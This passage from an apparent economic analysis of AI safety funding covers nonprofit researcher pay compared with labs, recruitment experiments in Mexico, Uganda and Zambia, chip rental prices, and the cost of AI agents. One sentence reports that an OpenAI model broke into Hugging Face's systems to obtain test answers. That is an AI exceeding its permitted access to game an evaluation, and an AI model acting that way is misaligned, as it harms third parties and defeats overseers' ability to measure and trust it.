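Defenders of higher pay answer that salaries direct people to the jobs where they are most useful. In the example, that benefit is worth $100,000. It would be worth far more if the second charity valued her work at only $50,000, and that charity would then drop out of the bidding before her pay rose at all. Bidding is therefore most wasteful when the jobs are nearly equally valuable, because pay rises a lot for a small improvement. Salaries are also an unreliable sign of where people are most useful, since a charity may offer high pay because the job matters,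 because it has a rich funder, or because difficult managers make it hard to keep staff.

A stronger reply is that raises at nonprofits may keep the researcher in safety work she would otherwise leave, since her real alternative may be a lab job at a million dollars. METR compares its base salaries with those of the labs, which suggests retention more than bidding among charities. But a raise helps retain only people who are seriously thinking of leaving, and everyone else on the team usually gets it too.

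High pay can also bring in people from other fields. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that is scathing about METR's security, reports that in September 2026 METR was advertising for a cyberforensics specialist, who investigates computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583. That range starts about 40% above the bottom of METR's general technical scale. Most people with those skills work for security firms and large companies, so whoever takes the job will probably be new to AI safety. This is weak evidence about alignment researchers, though, because they cannot be hired from an established industry in the same way.

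MATS likewise invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience to apply for its winter 2027 programme if they show strong reasoning and research potential. If it still discounts experience in distant fields as heavily as it did in summer 2026, the invitation may increase the number of applicants more than the number of fellows.

Funders could try to stop the bidding by limiting salaries. An agreement among the charities to do this would almost certainly break American antitrust law. A funder that set a ceiling in its own grants would face less legal risk, because courts weigh the effects of many restrictions between a buyer and its suppliers instead of banning them outright. In *State Oil v. Khan* (1997), for instance, the Supreme Court took that approach to a supplier's ceiling on its dealers' prices. But a salary ceiling would apply equally to raises that merely outbid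 another charity and raises that keep somebody out of a lab.

### What labs would have done anyway

Someone new to the field can still add little if a lab would soon have done the same work. Labs have commercial reasons to make their models reliable and secure, so they will pay for some safety work whatever donors do. Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 million on monitoring its models. A nonprofit then publishes tools that do $2 million worth of that work, and the lab cuts its budget to $8 million. The total amount of monitoring is unchanged, and the nonprofit's donor has saved the lab $2 million.

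This has mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Incidents like that give labs more reason to spend on security themselves. A nonprofit working on a problem that every lab now wants to solve may be only a few months ahead of the labs.

Some people go further and argue that preventing small, visible failures can be harmful, because those failures are what persuade companies and governments to act. Relying on this is risky, because it assumes that warnings will come before anything irreversible happens and that the people who receive them will respond well.

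The basic argument holds for work that labs both want and can do, but much safety work doesn't meet both conditions. No lab can independently assess its own models, which is why OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Labs also have little commercial reason to work on verifying an international treaty, or on alignment ideas that may take ten years to produce results.

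Staff shortages weaken the argument further. If a lab has more safety projects than researchers and a nonprofit finishes one of them, the lab can move its staff to the next one instead of cutting its budget. The nonprofit's work then adds to the total amount of safety work done. But if the nonprofit staffed its project by hiring two researchers from that lab, the lab has lost about as much capacity as the nonprofit gained, and the donor has paid to move the work outside the lab.

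## How the level of pay changes who applies and who stays

No published experiment appears to have varied pay for AI safety jobs. The nearest evidence comes from three field experiments on public servants in Mexico and community health workers in Uganda and Zambia. Each randomly varied what applicants learned about the rewards of a job that involved helping others. A more rewarding offer attracted more capable people in Mexico and Zambia, with no sign that the recruits were less motivated, but in Uganda it put off the most socially motivated candidates.

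### Three recruitment experiments

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. A random 41 of its 106 recruitment sites offered 3,750 pesos a month, and the other 65 offered 5,000 (about $500 at the time). Applicants then sat a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation.

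The better-paid sites drew stronger candidates. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job, scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test and were more conscientious. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. However, they were about as likely as the other candidates to report having volunteered in the past year, and ten percentage points less likely to report having done charity work.

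The higher salary also helped to fill the posts. At the lower salary, 43% of the people selected for a job took it, compared with 58% at the higher one. Few people refused outright at either salary. Most of the gap arose because recruiters, calling back three or four weeks after the exam, could reach more of the candidates selected at the higher salary.

The better-paid sites had 26% more applicants, and 35% more of the selected candidates took the job. Multiplying the two increases gives about 71% more recruits for 33% more pay, a supply elasticity of about 2.15. But the rise in applications could be due to chance. If pay had no effect on the number of applicants, the elasticity would be only 1.07. Including raises for everyone else, each extra recruit would then cost an employer about 1.9 salaries instead of 1.5.

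Pay mattered most for unattractive postings. At either salary, about 80% of the candidates whom recruiters reached accepted a job within 100 km of home. When the job was more than 200 km away, acceptance stayed near 80% at the higher salary but fell to 25% at the lower one.

For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting rural Ugandan women as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households, give health advice and earn a margin on the medicines and household goods they sell. Their incomes vary widely, so Deserranno could describe the same job in three ways. Some women read that they would earn at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

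Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants, according to BRAC University's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*. But women who had already volunteered in health were less likely to apply when the advertised earnings were high. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes a second experiment, in which 6,845 other women read the leaflets but could not apply. Advertising the highest earnings raised from 40% to 47% the share who thought the job put private goals and earning money ahead of social goals.

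The women recruited with the low pay figure carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, those recruited with the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. J-PAL reports this as a 72% higher dropout rate, which implies that about 33% of them had left, compared with about 19% of the women recruited with the low figure.

Some of the promoters may have quit out of disappointment, since few earned close to 200,000 shillings. A later paper by other economists attributes the same 14-point gap to recruits earning less than they expected. If so, the result is better evidence of what happens when an employer advertises pay that most recruits will not get than of the kind of person high pay attracts.

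*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. The government was recruiting two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. In 24 districts, posters stressed the chance of promotion to better-paid jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. In another 24, they stressed serving the community. Neither poster mentioned a salary. All the recruits then learned about the same career opportunities during a year of training, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what they hoped to gain.

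The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants scored slightly lower on concern for the community, though the difference could be due to chance. The best-qualified candidates were equally committed in both groups. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. These recruits were no more likely to leave, even though promotion turned out to be rare. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training.

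### Why the effects on motivation differed

The three employers made different kinds of offer and chose their recruits in different ways.

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between offers | 33% in salary | Up to 29-fold in the advertised figure | Promotion or community service |
| Candidates per post | About 6 | 2 to 3 | About 5 |
| How the employer chose | At random among those who passed a reasoning test | One recruiter's judgement | Panels that favoured good exam results |
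| Motivation under the better offer | Slightly higher | Lower | Same among the best candidates |

Applicants can use pay to judge what a job is like. The Ugandan women knew little about the role, so very high pay made it look like a sales job. Mexican applicants already had some idea of what a government job involved, and both salaries were within the normal range for the area.

The effect also depends on whether abler people tend to be more motivated. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, each person has a market value and a taste for public service. If the two are unrelated, a higher salary brings in people who care less about service, because the job no longer requires much sacrifice. If people with a higher market value also care more about service, a higher salary can attract applicants who are both abler and more motivated, as it did in Mexico.

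Ashraf and colleagues add that a talented Zambian who could earn more elsewhere would apply only out of strong concern for the community. Better career prospects therefore lowered commitment mainly among weaker applicants, whom the panels rarely chose. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points. BRAC had fewer candidates to choose from, so it was less able to undo the effect of its advert.

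### How closely these jobs resemble safety research

None of the three groups of applicants had options like an AI researcher's. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. Most of the Zambians were farmers, and the Ugandan job took about fifteen hours a week. Incomes were also low in all three experiments. An extra $10,000 probably matters less to someone earning $300,000 than a third more pay did to a Mexican graduate looking for work.

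Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares the different job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists received. Employers that let their scientists publish research offered roughly a quarter less pay. This discount does not show up when comparing one scientist with another, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

If AI researchers valued freedom as much as Stern's biologists did, a $960,000 offer from a nonprofit would be as attractive as $1.28 million from a lab, the average Anthropic spends per employee. METR's package is worth less than half of the $960,000, so Stern's discount explains only part of the gap that METR's researchers accept. They may also be worried about AI risk, unwilling to work for a lab, or without an offer from one. The comparison is also limited because the biologists didn't have to decide whether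 an employer's main product was dangerous.

The Zambian reasoning applies well to researchers who do have a lab offer. The fraction of pay they give up is

1 − (pay accepted / best pay available elsewhere)

Someone who chooses METR's $419,000 over $1.28 million gives up 67% of the higher pay. If METR's package rose to $600,000, they would still give up 53%, so a large raise would hardly weaken the evidence that they care about the work.

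A researcher whose best alternative pays $200,000 takes no pay cut by joining METR, and a raise will attract more people like that. If METR can identify the best candidates, the extra applicants only take up some interviewing time. An organisation that is bad at judging candidates faces a greater risk, because after raising pay it could fill its posts with people who are neither the most skilled nor the most committed.

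The Ugandan result is most relevant to new nonprofits. Applicants can learn what METR does from its reports, so they infer little from a high salary. But if an unknown group advertises $500,000 for vaguely described research, applicants may mistake it for another AI company. The group could easily reduce that risk by describing the work in detail. BRAC responded to Deserranno's findings by stressing in its recruitment that the role is voluntary and playing down the money.

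### The dispute over nonprofit pay

Supporters of substantial pay base their argument on how much a good researcher's work is worth. Suppose a funder values someone's work at $2 million a year and pays $250,000 for it. A $50,000 raise pays for itself if it makes the work 2.5% more valuable. It could do this by attracting a slightly better person, or by letting the same person live nearer the office and pay for help with chores.

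Critics reply that a charity's director can spend only the charity's budget, not the value of its work. That is a good reason for directors to be careful, but a funder can consider the full value of the work when it sets the budget. A more serious objection is that the better candidate may come from another safety group, in which case the field gains much less than 2.5%.

The experiments partly support the claim that higher pay attracts more applicants. Applications rose by 36% in Uganda, but the 26% rise in Mexico could be due to chance, and the career posters in Zambia brought no more applicants than the community posters. Balgova, Tekleselassie and colleagues (2025), in *Wage information and applicant selection*, randomly showed or withheld the wage in real job adverts. Showing it did not change the number or quality of applicants on average, but well-paid jobs gained applicants and poorly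 paid ones lost them. A nonprofit that raises its salaries should therefore also publish them in its adverts.

Low pay can exclude committed people with children, student debt or high medical bills, while people with savings or wealthy families can still afford to apply. A charity can't easily detect this from its applicants. Even if those who ask for $50,000 look no better than those who ask for $10,000, the best candidates may never have applied because they assumed the charity would pay too little.

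Critics of high pay mostly accept this point. One worried about salaries above about $150,000, or 120% of what other employers pay, but had no objection to $80,000. Avoiding hardship is a strong reason to pay a junior employee enough to live on in an expensive city, but a weak reason to pay a researcher $400,000 instead of $300,000.

There is the least evidence on how pay affects retention. None of the three experiments gave existing staff a raise, so they can't show whether a raise would have kept people who were about to leave. The Ugandan dropouts suggest a risk for nonprofits that advertise very wide salary ranges. Someone who applies because of METR's upper limit of $503,000 and is offered $286,000 may feel misled, although unlike the Ugandan recruits, they will know their pay before they start.

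Supporters of lower pay care most about decisions that a manager cannot check. A researcher who cares about reducing risk may choose a dull but important question, while one who doesn't may choose whatever is most interesting or most likely to lead to a better job. Operations managers who hire people like themselves could gradually change an organisation's values. Willingness to accept lower pay is harder to fake than enthusiasm in an interview because it costs the candidate money, and this matters more once candidates have learned what safety groups like to hear.

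According to Fore, who does not identify the original source, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is similarly concerned that the company's enormous financial rewards could make it harder to retain employees who are committed to its mission. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy.

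The question is a weak test because candidates can easily give the answer the company wants. Fore also reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's hiring process. Accepting a large pay cut would be better evidence, but Anthropic can't observe that while it pays as much as its rivals.

The best reply to the signalling argument is that people willing to accept low pay don't necessarily have good judgement about how to reduce risk. Many people with no interest in AI take modest salaries at ordinary charities. In surveys of the general public led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, willingness to give to others had a correlation of only about 0.24 with a preference for the most effective ways of helping, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. That isn't negligible in personality research, though, and the true figure could be higher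 or lower because the researchers chose some questions for their ability to predict interest in effective altruism.

People also choose lower pay for reasons unrelated to values. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2018), in *How Wage Announcements Affect Job Search*, randomly assigned wages to pairs of similar vacancies. The better-paid job attracted more interest, but some people who saw both showed interest only in the worse-paid one. Economists would expect this if applicants weigh pay against their chances of getting the job. A candidate may therefore accept a low salary because they expect little competition, or because nobody else has made an offer.

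A pay cut is informative only when the employer knows what the candidate has turned down. Previous research, references and realistic work tests are usually better evidence of judgement than a pay cut. Staff can also show commitment by donating. One person considering a lab safety job promised friends to give away any salary above what their alternative would have paid. Donating lets people show that money isn't their motive without excluding those who need it. However, an employer could hardly require it, and people may not keep a promise they made before the money arrived.

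A nonprofit that asks for donations or criticises AI companies may lose public trust if its staff seem to be getting rich from the work, regardless of what kind of person high pay attracts. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, paid much less than its staff could have earned in the private sector, partly so that they would visibly have something at stake. In their Nature essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue more generally that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven teams instead of chasing stars with enormous pay.

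It is hard to say how much trust charities would lose by paying full market wages. One donor who was uneasy about the practice gave it only about 2% of the weight in deciding where to donate. Fear of criticism can also make hiring harder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety and related causes, has long struggled to hire full-time grantmakers, partly because high pay for people who handle charitable money can look like self-dealing.

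Low pay can also damage independence. An evaluator who earns a third of what a lab pays may soften a critical report in the hope of working there one day. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) warns that society could lose the expertise to govern AI as labs draw academics away from universities. If that is right, the public has an interest in paying independent experts enough to stay independent.

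On the whole, the evidence favours substantial pay for researchers at nonprofits that can judge candidates well. Recruits in Mexico and Zambia showed no loss of motivation, and the Ugandan result involved an unfamiliar job and a misleading figure. The case is much weaker for staff whose alternatives pay no more than the nonprofit does, since the nonprofit can compete for them without raising pay.

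### Why a lab with a safety mission pays so much

If people accept less money for work they believe in, Anthropic should be able to pay less than its rivals, and it may do so to some extent. OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 was higher than Anthropic's average total compensation in the third quarter of 2026, but the figures cover different years and depend on each company's share price. Any discount is small compared with the pay gap between labs and nonprofits.

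The most likely reason is that a large employer has to attract people who do not share its mission. Suppose a lab needs 70 engineers. Forty candidates care about its mission and would join for $700,000, while everyone else wants $1 million. Paying each person their minimum would cost $58 million, but with a single pay scale the lab must offer everyone $1 million, which brings the total to $70 million. The extra $12 million goes to the 40 engineers who would have joined for less.

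The lab could try to pay committed engineers less, but they would soon find out and could move to a rival. They may also be worth more than their colleagues in work that is hard to measure, such as noticing a safety problem nobody asked them to look for. This advantage may be modest, since everyone a frontier lab hires tends to be highly motivated. Committed engineers are also scarce, partly because some people who worry about AI refuse to work for any frontier lab.

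Altruistic staff may want high pay too, because they can give it away. An Anthropic employee whose pledge qualified for the highest match could send four shares to charity for each one they donated. A pay cut would reduce the good that employee could do unless the company spent the savings equally well.

Nonprofits could face the same difficulty as they grow. A group of ten can limit its hiring to people who care deeply about safety and would accept a modest salary. If it grows to 200, it may need engineers and managers who see it as one employer among several, and the salaries they require will tend to set the pay of everyone in similar jobs.

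### Four ways to set pay

Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers on $250,000, five of whom lead teams, and ten operations staff on $150,000. Its yearly pay bill is $6.5 million. Labs would offer each researcher a base salary of $400,000 plus $800,000 in shares, and the operations staff could earn $200,000 elsewhere. (These figures are invented.)

| Pay rule | Yearly pay bill | Likely to attract | Likely to lose |
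|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of total market pay | $15.6m | Researchers with large lab offers | Operations staff, whose pay falls to $120,000 |
| Market base salary without shares | $10.0m | Experienced people who want a comfortable income | People who want wealth, or shares to give away |
| $400,000 for the five team leaders only | $7.25m | Senior researchers | Other researchers who resent the gap |
| Current pay, with a fifth of research time for people's own projects | $6.5m | Researchers who value independence | People with high living costs |

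Paying everyone the same fraction of market pay may be hardest on lower-paid staff, even though an equal proportional cut seems fair. 60% of a lab package is still $720,000, while 60% of an operations salary may be hard to live on in San Francisco. The total bill also depends heavily on how the nonprofit defines market pay. If it counts only base salaries, the bill falls from $15.6 million to $6 million. If it includes shares and the labs double their share awards, the bill rises to $25.2 million, so donors pay more because companies are bidding against each other for staff.

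Matching base salaries, as METR does, avoids that exposure. Researchers can keep an ordinary professional standard of living but give up most of a lab package, so the nonprofit can still infer something about their commitment from the pay cut. In the example, matching costs $3.5 million a year more than current pay, enough for 14 extra researchers at $250,000 each if the nonprofit could find them. Matching is less useful for operations staff, because they give up nothing by accepting $200,000.

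Some nonprofits want operations staff who are unusually interested in the cause, and may have to pay more to hire them. 80,000 Hours once offered £58,400 for an operations specialist with a year's experience, when a project manager with two or three years at a London law firm might have earned £40,000 to £50,000. Whether that was too much depends on what the people it wanted to hire could have earned elsewhere, not on what others with the same job title earned.

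Raising pay only for the team leaders costs $750,000, about a fifth as much as matching base salaries for everyone. This approach makes most sense when a few people determine how much the rest can achieve, as research leaders may in AI safety. But if the other 15 researchers demanded and got raises half as large, the cost would rise to almost $1.9 million. This approach also rewards staff for collecting outside offers, even when they don't intend to leave. Some employers value equality more. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, has used the same salary bands whichever cause its staff work on.

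Research freedom costs the funder money even though it leaves the pay bill unchanged. A fifth of the researchers' time costs $1 million in salaries. If their own projects are half as valuable to the funder as the assigned work, the funder loses $500,000 worth of research a year. The loss could be much smaller if researchers are better than their managers at choosing questions, which is often why they want freedom.

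Labs also have non-cash attractions. Frazier points out that their staff can use models months before the public can, which matters to anyone who wants to study the most capable systems. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) reports that employers of AI workers increasingly combine high pay with generous benefits, and that this practice is spreading from the largest firms to smaller ones. Flexible hours or long parental leave may therefore distinguish a nonprofit less than they once did. Labs can less easily match a nonprofit's freedom to publish findings that embarrass them.

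A funder could find out what such freedom is worth to researchers by asking them. In the survey in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, academics imagine that their institution offers them $1 million in unrestricted research funding if they take a smaller salary for five years, and they state the smallest salary they would accept. A funder could similarly ask lab employees for the smallest salary they would accept at a nonprofit that let them choose their own topics, and how a larger compute budget would change their answer. People may overstate in a survey how much pay they would give up, so the nonprofit would then need to make some real offers at different salaries.

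## The price of compute for safety research

Nonprofits compete for researchers partly by offering them compute. In 2026 chips became more expensive to rent, while using AI models became cheaper. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that the cost of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November. Safety groups account for far less than 1% of the market, so they caused neither change.

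### Four ways to get compute

A researcher who rents chips controls everything that runs on them. Researchers need this control to study a model's internal workings, or to train a model with a deliberate flaw and see whether an audit finds it. Researchers outside the labs usually do both with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because labs don't let other people copy their closed models onto rented machines.

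Much other work can run on an AI lab's computers. Researchers send text to a model and pay per token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Outsiders test closed models this way, and many experiments in which one model monitors another need only this kind of access.

Some companies give researchers free credits. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models. The credits pay for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). The lab suggests fine-tuning a model on defensive cybersecurity skills and measuring how much its offensive skills also improve. It also suggests fine-tuning models adversarially to find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed.

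At mid-October prices, $50,000 would rent an eight-H100 server for about 95 days. That is generous for a student's project but small for a team. Credits also tie researchers to one company's service, and an evaluator that relies on a lab's credits has a reason to please that lab.

Shared clusters, or groups of linked chips, are the remaining option. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has run one that outside safety researchers could use for free, and the US government's National AI Research Resource pilot has given academics time on public and donated machines. Users typically apply for a fixed allocation and then queue. A doctoral student can plan around these limits more easily than an evaluator who has two weeks to test a model before its release.

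### Chip rents in 2026

Several firms publish rental prices, using different methods. The table includes two later Nvidia chips, the H200 and the B200. The prices from Ornn, a platform for trading compute, appear in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Chip | Measure | Price per chip-hour |
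|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | H100 | Ornn | $2.69 |
| 7 September | H100 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| 7 September | H200 | Ornn | $4.56 |
| 7 September | B200 | Ornn | $6.75 |
| 16 October | H100 | Index of completed rentals | $2.74 |
| 12–18 October | H100 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in a month, although a four-year-old chip would normally be losing value. 정 attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies to return to the H100.

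The index of completed H100 rentals rose by 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October. Its October price was 16% lower than Ornn's September price, but this doesn't show that rents fell, because only figures from the same index can show a trend.

Advertised H100 prices in mid-October were 29% above the price of completed rentals. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, because they use different data and cover different periods. The completed-rental index also gives more weight to high-volume rentals, where big customers can usually negotiate the price. A charity that rents one server for a week will probably pay closer to the advertised price.

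The market weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays that article, says rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks. Short-term rents fell less. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) from about $15 an hour to $10 to $12.

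财联社 gives two causes: new US export controls left more chips on the American market, and higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres reduced AI companies' demand. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic was returning chips.

It is too early to say whether this decline will last. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rent of a B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, up from about $9.09 a week earlier. H100 and H200 rents also rose that week, while rent for the newer B300 fell.

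### What a fixed grant buys

If H100 rents rose at a steady pace over the year to November, they rose by about 42% between mid-January and mid-October. October's price of $2.74 would then imply a January price of about $1.93.

| | Mid-January (estimated) | Mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent per hour | $1.93 | $2.74 |
| Chip-hours for $100,000 | 51,800 | 36,500 |
| Days an eight-chip server could run | 270 | 190 |

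The grant buys 30% less compute in October, and the full January plan would cost $142,000. Ornn's jump in late summer shows that the rise was not steady, so the true loss could be well above or below 30%. For a charity that spends a fifth of its budget on renting chips, a 42% rise in rental prices adds about 8% to its input prices.

### Dearer chips and cheaper work

A higher hourly rental price doesn't always make research more expensive, because newer chips do more in an hour. In September, a B200 cost about twice as much to rent as an H100. The speed-up depends on the job, but if a B200 hypothetically finished one three times as fast, that job would cost 31% less than on an H100. A group that can't adapt its software to the new chip gets none of that saving.

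Better models have cut costs much more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year, a much bigger change than a 60% rise in chip rents.

Token prices fell in 2026 even as chip rents rose. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it. If so, investors are paying part of safety researchers' model bills, and prices could rise again when the price war ends.

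How much a safety group gains depends on what it uses models for. A team that needs a model to sort thousands of transcripts can switch to the cheapest one that does the job well enough. METR has to test the newest models, whatever they cost to run, and the longer tasks it now sets them use more tokens. Token price indices may not show this difference. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, for example, blends the prices of frontier and open-weight models into a single rate. Token prices hardly matter to someone studying an open model's internals on rented H100s.

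### Safety's share of the market

No one publishes a total for safety nonprofits' spending on compute, but even a generous estimate is tiny compared with the market. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the data centre leases signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion by mid-October. If nonprofits spent a fifth of the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 on compute, that would be $370 million, or 0.03% of the value of those leases. All $1.85 billion would be 0.14%.

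Leases and grants both commit money for several years, so the comparison is reasonable, though rough. Many leases cover buildings and power but not chips, so the figure probably overstates safety's share of all compute spending.

Safety nonprofits are therefore price-takers. If they doubled their compute spending, total demand would rise by about 0.03%. The percentage rise in price equals that increase divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. Even if the two elasticities added up to only 0.5, meaning that buyers and sellers hardly respond to price, the price would rise by 0.06%, or $60 on a $100,000 grant.

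A few large grants could plausibly raise pay for senior safety researchers, but safety funders' purchases don't noticeably raise the price of compute. Demand from AI labs does, which reduces how much compute a grant buys. Funders can't prevent this by buying less, so they have no reason to hold back for fear of raising the price.

### Where money alone is not enough

Short compute contracts can cost much more than long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay per megawatt of data centre capacity, a common measure for large deals. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. That two- to fourfold gap is large, though the deals also differ in other ways, such as signing date and the chips they cover.

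A charity with a two-year grant can't sign a five-year contract. A large funder could sign one and share the chips among its grantees, but it would take on the risk that prices fall. After a 30% to 40% drop like the one in November, a funder that signed at the old price would pay 43% to 67% more than a new customer.

Very large clusters are hard to rent for short periods at any price. A thousand B200s would cost about $4.9 million for 30 days at Ornn's September price, if a provider were willing to commit that many linked chips for just one month. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that rents for the big clusters used to train large models were still rising, according to 财联社. Most safety experiments need far fewer chips, so safety groups are better placed than the labs to benefit from the November price cuts.

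Labs can also restrict access to their models. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from running third-party agents such as OpenClaw on their plans, because constant use by agents cost too much under a flat monthly fee. OpenAI allowed such use for $23 a month. Researchers who can no longer run agents on a flat-rate plan can usually pay per token instead, so the restriction is in effect a large price rise.

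Evaluators can't buy access to a lab's unreleased models or to the records of how it trained them. The lab decides who may see these, so even an evaluator with a large compute budget needs its permission.

### AI agents in place of researchers

Compute can also do some of a researcher's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. In October the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than METR's package of about $419,000 for a researcher.

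The figure will soon be out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured that growth in dollars at list prices. The heaviest users also use far more than the median, with a top figure of $23,000 a day in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, whereas a nonprofit without credits or a discount pays the list price.

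A nonprofit with ten researchers, each paid $419,000, has a payroll of $4.2 million. If each used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, the AI bill would be $6 million, and compute would go from a minor expense to 59% of payroll and AI spending combined. A later 20% pay rise would add 8% to that total instead of 20%. The nonprofit's costs would depend less on competition for staff and much more on the prices the labs charge.

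The $600,000 is better spent on agents if they add more output than new hires would for the same money. At a supply elasticity of 1.9, a hire costs the nonprofit about $640,000 including raises for existing staff, so agents would need to raise each researcher's output by 94%. Without those raises, a hire would cost $419,000 and agents would need to raise output by 143%.

There are two rough estimates of the actual gain. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could then do as much as the whole team had done without agents, each person's output would rise by 67%. In an October assessment of Anthropic, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained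 most of the speed-up, which would mean a gain of up to 90%. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic's researchers may use agents more or less heavily than OpenAI's.

Both estimates are below the 94% gain needed to break even, so a nonprofit paying list prices should probably not copy OpenAI's level of use. A smaller amount could still be well worth buying, because people tend to give AI the most suitable tasks first. For the price of an eleventh researcher at $419,000, the nonprofit could give each of its ten researchers about $42,000 of AI use a year, which would pay off if it made them 10% more productive. If token prices halved, OpenAI's level of use would need to raise output by 47% to break even.

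### Checking the agents' work

OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

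These rates matter because someone has to check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $210 an hour. An agent attempts it for $100, and the researcher spends an hour checking its work. If the agent has failed, the researcher does the task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3 hours | $630 |
| 25% | 3 hours 15 minutes | $780 |
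| 46% | 2 hours 37 minutes | $650 |
| 79% | 1 hour 38 minutes | $440 |

Delegating saves staff time only if checking the agent's work takes less time than the task's length multiplied by the success rate. At a 46% success rate, the limit for a three-hour task is about 83 minutes. In the middle case, using the agent costs $20 more but frees 23 minutes of a researcher's time, which may be worth the extra money to a nonprofit that can't fill its posts.

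Some errors get past the first check. On 7 October, one day after releasing AI-generated results, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error. Others can verify a proof line by line, but it is much harder to check whether an agent has correctly judged that a model is safe to release. Safety groups may therefore save less time than OpenAI does.

Agents also need chips for their experiments. In mid-2026, agents spent more than $10,000, several months' worth of a researcher's tools budget, trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though a more careful set-up would have used fewer chips. The best agents achieved more per dollar than people for at most the first $3,000 or so, after which people did better. Newer models would probably improve on this, but the results suggest using agents for the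 first round of improvements and people for the rest.

### The people who direct the agents

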